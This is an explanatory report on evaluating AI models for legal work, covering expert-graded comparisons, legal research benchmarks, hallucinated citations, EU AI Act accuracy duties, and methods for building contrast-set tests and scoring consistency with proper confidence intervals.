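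| Images from real drives | Recorded positions and movements | How much evidence is enough |
| Traffic signs | Descriptions written by the researchers | Whether a description matches the regulations |
| Financial promotions | One researcher's labels, under rules fixed in advance | What counts as a good outcome |
| Armed conflict | Checklists written by experts in military law | Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive |

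In driving and medicine, evidence outside the text can often show whether an answer is right. Later images show whether the car was moving, and a scan can confirm a blood clot. A wrong answer then fails, however convincing it sounds. In finance and armed conflict, the final check is usually another reader, who may give credit for the same phrases that misled the model.

The experts' checklists in WARBENCH reduce this risk by replacing a broad legal judgment with narrower questions. On a sample of 27 scenarios, LLM judges agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time with the checklists and 71 per cent without them. The remaining error rate of about 11 per cent is larger than the average gain from reasoning. Some of the errors may cancel out because the same judges grade answers with and without reasoning, but the gain is still too uncertain to justify reporting it to decimal places.

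A test can sometimes avoid relying on a disputed judgment. Two military lawyers may disagree about whether an attack is lawful, but both should accept that adding civilians to the target area cannot make it easier to justify. Two regulators may disagree about whether a promotion is fair, but should accept that removing its only clear warning about losses cannot make it fairer. A model that judged the attack easier to justify or the promotion fairer after these changes would be wrong, even though nobody can say for certain how it should have judged the original versions.

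## Expert grading and legal work in practice

Lawyers who disagree about the right answer to a question may still agree on which of two answers is better. Researchers have used such comparisons, along with realistic research and drafting tasks, to test models on legal work that has no simple answer key.

### Professors compare answers blind

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 US law professors to compare short answers about contract law. The professors, who all taught from the same casebook, submitted questions like those first-year students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions from colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the casebook, answered all 40. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between anonymous answers, each time choosing the one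 they would rather give a student.

The models won 75.33 per cent of their comparisons with professors. Individual professors won between 3 and 51 per cent of their comparisons with the models. Gemini won 74 per cent of its comparisons on hypotheticals, which require applying the law to new facts, and nearly the same share, 77 per cent, on questions about particular cases and statutes.

The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning. On average, they flagged 3.53 per cent of the models' answers and 12.06 per cent of their colleagues', though the rate for individual colleagues ranged from 1 to 40 per cent. These flags are the study's closest measure of errors, but a professor might flag an answer because it was confusing rather than wrong.

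The conditions favoured the models. Professors had instructions to spend no more than three minutes on an answer, do no research and imagine a long line of students waiting. The study therefore compares models with hurried professors, not with professors' best work. Answers were only about 90 words long, which leaves little room for a chain of exceptions. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other measured features of style explained only part of the models' lead. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part.

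### What a preference leaves open

In one of the hypotheticals, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. Under the modern American rule, the offer becomes irrevocable once the swimmers have begun, so the winner can claim the prize. The hypothetical resembles a classic textbook example, in which someone promises $100 for walking across the Brooklyn Bridge and revokes the offer when the walker is halfway over. Professors who saw only a model's answer could not tell whether it had applied the rule or recognised the example.

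Salinas and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain good answers to hypotheticals, because the exact facts seldom appear in training data. This is a reasonable argument against word-for-word recall, but a model can match new facts to a familiar example. A second version of the hypothetical, in which the promisor revokes before anyone has started to prepare for the race, would be a better test because the winner of the race should then lose the legal claim.

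A preference also combines several qualities, since the professors had to consider clarity, accuracy and usefulness for teaching, then make an overall choice. A clear answer with a small mistake could beat a correct but less clear one. The professors agreed with each other more often than a general preference for the models' answers would explain, which suggests that they shared a standard for good answers.

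### Legal research against a lawyer baseline

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. Law firms supplied the reference answers. The lawyers could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 per cent of the grade, the quality of the sources for 40 and presentation for 10.

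The products scored between 74 and 78 per cent and the lawyers 69. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost marks partly because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answers. It also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75 per cent of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, their average lead was 9 points. Those margins would give the products an overall lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the published totals show a lead of 5 to 9. The margins must use a different measure from the totals, or contain a mistake.

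Scores were 14 points lower on average for the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. Every participant struggled with the only question that required a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source, and ChatGPT and the lawyers got the law right but cited too few authoritative sources. These failures are weak evidence of whether the products could apply a rule once they had found it.

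### Unemployment law in 50 states

LaborBench tests state surveys on a much larger scale, with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The official answers come from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used LaborBench to test survey tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal research companies, and STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped build. All figures in the table are percentages.

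| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 50 | 91 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 69 | 29 |
| STARA | 83 | 76 | 87 |
| STARA, after corrections to the official answers | 92 | 94 | 89 |

The tools' error counts imply that the official answer was "yes" for about 40 to 45 per cent of the questions. A program that always answered "no" would therefore have scored 55 to 60 per cent, about the same as Westlaw AI. But Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the context from its questions.

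Some of Westlaw AI's errors look like surface matching. When asked whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefit, it wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states, often citing laws that allow deductions for child support or for overpaid unemployment benefit. Those laws share the question's vocabulary but don't authorise the deduction. STARA made a similar mistake for Michigan, where the statute it cited only lets agencies share information about food stamps.

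The official answers also contained many mistakes. They marked 181 of STARA's "yes" answers as wrong, but when Afane and colleagues read the statutes, they found that 135 of these were right and the government's lawyers had missed the provision. Correcting the official answers raised STARA's accuracy to 92 per cent. That figure is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers did not check all of those tools' apparent errors in the same way. They also concentrated on cases where STARA disagreed with the official answers, so if both STARA and the government had missed a provision, STARA's wrong "no" could still count as correct.

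### Invented and unsupported citations

A research tool can also cite a case that does not exist, or a real case that does not support its claim. In an early study, Magesh and colleagues found that the commercial tools they tested hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries, although companies had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. Demir contrasts this with a rate of at least 58 per cent for general-purpose models at the time.

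The error rate depends heavily on the questions. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, responded to the 33 per cent figure for its tool by citing an error rate of 10 per cent from its own tests. Nobody outside the company can explain the difference without knowing which questions it used. Paxton AI, another company, advertised more than 94 per cent accuracy at recognising how later cases treat earlier ones. It had used a test of whether one case explicitly overruled another, and even programs that only count words get nearly perfect scores on that test.

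Newer models still invent citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) had models write legal documents and found that 6.57 per cent of GPT-5.1's citations were hallucinated, a higher rate than for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At that rate, if errors were independent, about half of documents with ten citations would contain at least one invented one. This rate is per citation rather than per query, so it does not show whether models have improved since the study by Magesh and colleagues. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

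*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must not only exist but also support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date. A model that cites a real case because its facts sound similar could fail to meet the second requirement.

### Long tasks with strict marking

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with search tools on 413 research questions written by practising lawyers. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every item on a marking list and all its citations check out. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9 per cent of its answers fully correct, although it earned 85.4 per cent of the marks with partial credit. Without tools, it got 8.7 per cent fully correct. Gemini 4 Carbon led the Vals AI leaderboard for *Legal Research Bench* (2026) on 5 November 2026,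 with 55.77 per cent.

The legal AI company Harvey has built a benchmark from longer assignments. In one, the model reads the contracts of a company that is for sale and writes a report on the clauses that a change of owner would trigger. In May 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1 per cent of the tasks. By 19 November, the top score in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) was 27.08 per cent, although changes to the tasks and software make the two figures hard to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* separately tests models on Harvey's private tasks and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination.

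| Test, late 2026 | What counts as success | Best model | Score, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | A correct short answer | Claude Fable 5 | 88.56 |
| Legal Research Bench | Every marking item met and every source valid | Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.77 |
| HLAB-Vals-1.1 | Every marking item met | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08 |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Every marking item met and no material hallucination | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8 |

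Much of the difference comes from how the tasks are marked. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.30 per cent of the individual criteria in Harvey's tasks. A model that met each of 35 independent criteria with that probability would complete about 27 per cent of tasks (0.963³⁵). The strict score, which requires every criterion to be met, is useful because a lawyer may need every part of a report to be right, but it does not show that the model's reasoning breaks down on long tasks.

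Marking lists can also miss false information that a model adds to its answer. In Artificial Analysis' results, Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0 per cent of the criteria but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, which reduced its final score to 8.9 per cent. Astra for Law 6.2 met slightly fewer criteria, 94.4 per cent, but averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task.

Unlike staged tasks, these tests do not give separate scores for finding the law and applying it. The closest they come to testing rule application is a group of questions in Legal Research Bench that require models to reconcile several authorities, some of which conflict. Models got 20.4 per cent of these fully correct, compared with 29.9 per cent of the others. They may do worse on these questions because they choose the more familiar authority, which would be surface matching, or because it is difficult to find all the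 authorities.

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

Finck (2026) argues in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law* that existing benchmarks mostly measure ancillary, paralegal tasks, and that none can evaluate doctrinal reasoning, the interpretation of law at the core of legal work. Finck considers this gap a legal problem as well as a scientific one.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The high-risk category includes systems intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts, but not systems for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments. Finck argues that the accuracy requirement can have no practical meaning for judicial AI systems until a benchmark for doctrinal reasoning exists. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) found no adopted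 standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling that clarifies what "appropriate" means.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses like this one. The binding date is in the latest consolidated text of the Act.

The claim that no benchmark exists depends on what counts as doctrinal reasoning. *BenGER* contains 596 exam-style cases and 531 short doctrinal tasks in German law, so researchers can already measure how well models apply settled doctrine. Finck's argument is stronger for contested interpretation, such as whether the man on his way to the dentist is a "patient". A fair test of such questions would have to accept more than one conclusion and grade the argument for each.

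The accuracy requirement could also become somewhat more specific without a general benchmark. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) notes that the Act takes a system's intended purpose into account. If a tool only finds earlier judgments, a court could measure its accuracy by how many relevant ones it misses. That measure would not be enough for a tool that recommends how to decide the case.

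### Does the process matter if the results are reliable?

Drozdov and colleagues deliberately score only the final answer, since different paths can lead to it. For some uses, a lawyer only needs to know whether the answers are correct. Suppose a firm uses a model to find break clauses in 50,000 leases, and a lawyer checks a random sample of 400 and finds no errors. The lawyer can then be 95 per cent confident that the error rate across all the leases is below about 0.75 per cent, whether the model applied a definition or matched familiar wording. Similarly, a lawyer who reads each statute that STARA cites doesn't need to know how STARA found it.

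This assurance covers only the leases from which the lawyer drew the sample. If Parliament changed the law on break clauses, a model that matched familiar wording might fail on new leases despite an excellent record. A low average error rate can also hide errors that always affect the same people. In the bridge example, a shortcut that worked for nearly every vehicle would still turn away every bakery van carrying a patient.

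Some legal duties concern how a decision was made. In one case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied. A plausible explanation written afterwards would not meet that duty if something else had determined the result. The AI Act's right to an explanation is less demanding. It covers the role of a high-risk system in a decision and the decision's main elements, which a public body could often describe without knowing what happened inside the model.

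Courts generally have to give reasons too. A judge who checks a model's draft and independently agrees with its reasoning can adopt the draft, as with a law clerk's. But a judge who accepts the result only because the tool is usually right has no legal reason to give the losing party. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) concludes that techniques such as supplying legal sources or adding formal logic solve some narrow problems but don't meet the need for justifiable reasoning where a judge has discretion.

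In systems that follow precedent, a bad reason can also cause harm in later cases, even if the original result was correct. Suppose a court rightly allows the minibus with the woman in labour to cross the bridge, but adopts a model's explanation that the exception covers any vehicle built to carry passengers. A lower court that followed this explanation would have to let an empty four-tonne minibus cross too.

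## How to build and read a test that separates the two

To check whether a model's reasoning would hold in later cases, an evaluator can include such cases in the test. Each single question is replaced by a group containing the original question and variants that each differ from it in one planned way.

### Writing a group

Suppose a parking rule allows Elm Street residents a permit unless their building has a car park with at least five spaces. Dana lives on Elm Street in a building with a ten-space car park. An evaluator can turn this case into five test items.

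| Item | Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | No permit |
| Paraphrase | "Dana's home is on Elm Street, and her building has parking for ten cars" | No permit |
| Irrelevant change | Dana is a nurse who works nights | No permit |
| Decisive factual change | The car park has three spaces | Permit |
| Changed rule | The exception now requires at least 20 spaces | Permit |

The last two changes alter only a number, so the new questions are about as hard as the old one. The night shifts are a better irrelevant detail than the colour of Dana's car, because they might tempt a reader to grant the permit. Half the groups should start from a case where the answer is "permit". Otherwise a model that always refused would average 60 per cent.

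When experts make small changes of this kind to alter the correct answer, the resulting items form what *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls a contrast set. Adversarial examples instead change a model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. The writers of a contrast set also don't choose items because a particular model fails on them, so the results are a better measure of how often models fail.

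### Checking the answers and the difficulty

If the rule exists as code, a program can compute the new answers. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a method for generating variants of reasoning problems, changes a probability in a question and reruns the code to get the new answer. But the code may not match the English text, as may have happened in the tax study, so a lawyer should also answer a sample of items from the text alone.

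Even simple questions need this checking. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 315 groups of elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They dropped 64 groups because fewer than three out of four people solved the original question. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 for faults such as ambiguous wording, a wrong official answer or a variant that changed the task. A legal test will probably need to drop at least as large a share of its questions.

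The evaluator should also give the variants to people, because a change may make a question harder for everyone. Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the original questions, and people answered 90.8 per cent of these correctly in the 136 groups the study kept. If the variants were equally hard and people's errors were independent, a person would get all four questions in a group right only about 68 per cent of the time (0.908⁴). A model's score on whole groups can therefore be lower than a human score on single questions even when the model is more reliable.

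Repeating questions is harder with people because they remember their earlier answers. Studdiford and Lupyan gave people everyday problems and, later in the same session, repeated the ones each person had got wrong. The two answers were moderately consistent, so some human errors are steady and others are slips. Putting the variants in separate sessions would reduce the effect of memory.

Finally, some groups of questions should stay private. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private. If the public and private groups are equally difficult, a much higher score on the public group suggests contamination.

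### Four scores from the same answers

Four measures describe the results of a test with yes-or-no answers:

- Average accuracy is the share of all items that the model answers correctly.
- Whole-group accuracy is the share of groups in which it answers every item correctly.
- The wrongly changed rate is the share of paraphrases and irrelevant changes for which its answer differs from its answer to the original.
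- The wrongly unchanged rate is the share of decisive factual changes and changed rules for which its answer stays the same.

Suppose three models each take a test with 20 groups of five items. Model A answers every item correctly in 16 groups, but in the other four it reads the exception backwards and gets every item wrong. In every group, Model B answers the original, the paraphrase and the irrelevant change correctly, but changes its answer for only one of the two decisive changes. Model C makes random errors on a fifth of the items, so the table gives its expected figures.

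| Model | Average accuracy, per cent | Whole groups, per cent | Wrongly changed, per cent | Wrongly unchanged, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 33 | 32 | 32 |

Model B often keeps the old answer when a small change reverses the law, which is what surface matching would produce. Model A applies most of the rules correctly and has a fault that a lawyer could find by reading the four failed groups. Both of its change rates are zero, although it got 20 items wrong. Model C's results show that a low whole-group score does not by itself establish surface matching, since scattered errors compound across a group.

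Larger groups can separate models more sharply because the same accuracy allows a wider range of fully correct groups. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) shows that if a model gives *a* correct answers on *n* pairs, the number of fully correct pairs must lie between *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and *a*/2, rounded down. A model with 80 per cent accuracy on 100 pairs has 160 correct answers, so it must get between 60 and 80 pairs fully right. With groups of five, the same accuracy allows anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent of groups to be fully right.

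Johnson and Marasović also propose a measure called relative consistency, the probability that a model would get no more groups entirely right than it actually did if its correct answers were scattered at random. In their example with 100 pairs, a model with 65 per cent accuracy and 45 per cent of pairs fully correct has a relative consistency of 93 per cent. A model with 75 per cent accuracy and 55 per cent of pairs fully correct has a relative consistency of 37 per cent. The second model is better to use, but the first is more consistent than expected from its accuracy. The calculation assumes that all items are equally hard. If some groups are hard throughout, correct answers will cluster in the easy ones and raise relative consistency.

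### The memorisation score

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, combined accuracy and inconsistency in one number. They used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. A program changed one statement, or part of one, so that the solution changed but the difficulty stayed similar. The memorisation score is

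accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

where the consistency ratio is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles, and 60 of those 80 after the change, its score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2.

Xie and colleagues point out that a low score shows reasoning only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing scores zero. A high score is also ambiguous, because it measures inconsistency, which can have causes other than memory. For example, a model that had never seen the puzzles but made random errors on a fifth of them would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

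Xie and colleagues have better evidence of memory because they trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on some puzzles and kept others back. The memorisation score was generally higher on the training puzzles, reaching about 0.5 on those with eight people. Changing a statement raised the score more than changing names or the order of statements did. When the researchers redefined knights as liars, accuracy fell nearly to zero, perhaps because the models associated knights with honesty, which would be surface matching.

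But the same training made the models better at unseen puzzles, including puzzles with a different number of people. As Llama3-8B memorised more of the training puzzles, it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles when they were changed. Memorisation and rule application can therefore increase together, so a high memorisation score does not show that a model cannot reason.

### Humanity's First Exam

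Kelly and colleagues' final test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. They gave each question six times to each of 18 models. Their main score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers. A single error lowers the score sharply. If a model gets a question right on five of its six attempts, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts are free of errors, so the question counts as one-third.

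The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 per cent. If its errors had been random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 per cent would have given it a stricter score of about 70 per cent (0.978¹⁶). It did better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

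Little of this shortfall is clear evidence of surface matching. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects. In about 8 per cent, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. These errors most resemble letting the empty ambulance cross the bridge. The percentages are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models in the test, classified the errors.

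The test also can't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. But most of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so the selection did not target them directly.

### Repeated trials

Legal questions need repeated trials too. The inconsistent answers that Posner and Saran mention come from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025). The researchers asked three models 500 questions based on US appeals in which the judges disagreed. They asked each question 20 times and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners across runs for 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 50.4 per cent.

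A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in them. The models' answers gave the arguments different weight from run to run, as the judges had. An evaluator should therefore build groups around settled rules.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the score. Averaging several answers to each question is safer. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats can cut it by two-thirds at most, so after a few repeats it is better to add groups.

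### Small samples and paired comparisons

Suppose a model gets 10 of 12 groups right, or 83 per cent. The usual 95 per cent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 62 to 104 per cent. The Wilson interval cannot exceed 100 per cent. With p for the observed share, n for the number of groups and z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

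The interval is roughly 55 to 95 per cent, so the model might be close to a coin toss or nearly perfect. Even 12 out of 12 gives an interval of 76 to 100 per cent, while the usual formula gives an interval of zero width for that score.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time, and less often on smaller tests. Invariance tests often use tiny samples. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five models each gave the same verdict on nine or ten of ten paraphrased pairs, so their scores differed by at most one pair.

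The evaluator should count groups rather than items, because items in the same group tend to be easy or hard together. For one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error.

Two models should be tested on the same groups, because this gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 groups right and the other gets 60. If they were tested on different groups, the 95 per cent interval for the ten-point difference would run from about −3 to 23 points, so the difference could be chance. If they were tested on the same groups, and the first model alone got 12 right, the second alone got 2 right, and both had the same result on the other 86, the interval would run from about 3 to 17 points.

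Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that adding averaging over repeated answers makes smaller differences detectable than pairing alone does. On a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models with scores near 50 per cent must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

Evaluators can also use such calculations to choose the size of a test in advance, and the software library *evalci* (2026) automates them. An evaluator would need about 350 groups for each model in separate tests to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 70 and 60 per cent. With the pairing in the example above, a little over 100 would be enough.

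If an LLM judge grades the answers, its bias affects all of them, so adding more groups cannot remove it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds an error that does not shrink as the test grows. In two applications in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), standard errors calculated without accounting for the choice of judge and prompt were 53 to 70 per cent too small. A simple program can mark yes-or-no answers, which avoids this problem.

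### Reading the results

The same score can have several causes, so an evaluator needs a second test for each likely explanation. For each one, the table gives the closest competing explanation and a test that would distinguish the two.

| Result pattern | Likely explanation | Nearest rival | Test to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public originals right, but old answers persist after a decisive change | Memory of the items | Cue-following | Write new cases with the same cues. A cue-follower will still make the errors |
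| Answers follow a theme in new cases too | Cue-following | Misreading the facts | Ask about the decisive fact without mentioning the rule |
| Errors occur where a fact is buried or indirect | Misreading the facts | Errors over many steps | List the facts plainly but keep the same number of steps |
| Whole groups wrong when the prompt omits the rule | Missing legal knowledge | Knowledge that the model does not use | Ask for the rule by itself, then repeat the case with a hint |
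| Accuracy falls as more steps are needed | Errors over many steps | A template that lacks one of the steps | Repeat the task and score each step. A template fails at the same step each time |
| Answers change after a paraphrase | Sensitivity to wording | Random variation | Repeat the original as often as the paraphrase |
| Strong models agree with each other but not with the official answer | An error in the answer key | A weakness the models share | Ask a lawyer to decide the case without seeing either answer |
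| Every item right, including in private groups | Rule application | A template that fits these cases | Add an exception to the exception |

Model B fits the first row if its originals came from public exams. But if it also missed half of the decisive changes in new, private groups, memory of the exams could not explain those misses. If the model correctly stated that Dana's car park had three spaces but still refused the permit, it had not misread that fact. Replacing "car park" with an invented word in both the rule and the case would show whether the familiar phrase caused the error.

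An evaluator who looks through enough failures will find some pattern by chance. To guard against this, the evaluator can set aside half of the groups at the start, form an explanation from the other half, and write down what it predicts for the set-aside groups before scoring them.
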